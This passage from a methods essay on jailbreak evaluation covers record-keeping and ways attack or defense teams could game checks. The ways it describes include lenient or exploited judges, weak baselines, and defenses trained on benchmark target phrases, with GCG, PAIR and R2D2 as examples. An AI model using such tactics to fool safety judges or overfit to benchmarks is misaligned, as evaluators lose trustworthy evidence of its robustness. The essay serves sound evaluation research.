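Missing records are often a bigger obstacle. Chouldechova and colleagues say that many of the problems they describe can't be corrected afterwards unless researchers saved very detailed data. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing records weren't sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues list what researchers should keep, including every prompt and response in order, failed calls and retries, the judge's original scores, and the reason each search stopped. They acknowledge that their own experiments don't document a saved history of attempts for each request.

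Successful responses may contain harmful instructions, which is a good reason not to publish everything. Gao, for example, publishes only summary results of a human check to avoid spreading harmful text. But a table with the number of flagged responses for each request contains no such text. For the attack paper in the example, the table would have 100 numbers, enough to calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Researchers could share the actual responses with a few trusted reviewers.

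### How authors could game the checks

An attack team could weaken the plain-request control by running it at a low temperature, where repeating a request achieves little. It could also choose a lenient judge, or use the judge's verdicts to guide the attack until it finds answers that fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack guided by verdicts and warns that it may unintentionally exploit the judge's mistakes. Using the same settings for the control and the attack, and a separate judge for the final score, would prevent most of this.

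A defense team could train its model on the benchmark. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a particular agreeable phrase, and common benchmarks supply that phrase. A model trained to avoid the phrase can resist these attacks and still be vulnerable to others. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defense trained against GCG. It also resisted other attacks that aim for the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those phrases.

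Teams could also follow the wording of the checks but not their purpose. A defense team might run a weak attack and call it adaptive, and either side might run an experiment privately before registering it. Readers can catch some of this in published records, but a retest by people with no stake in either paper is harder to game.
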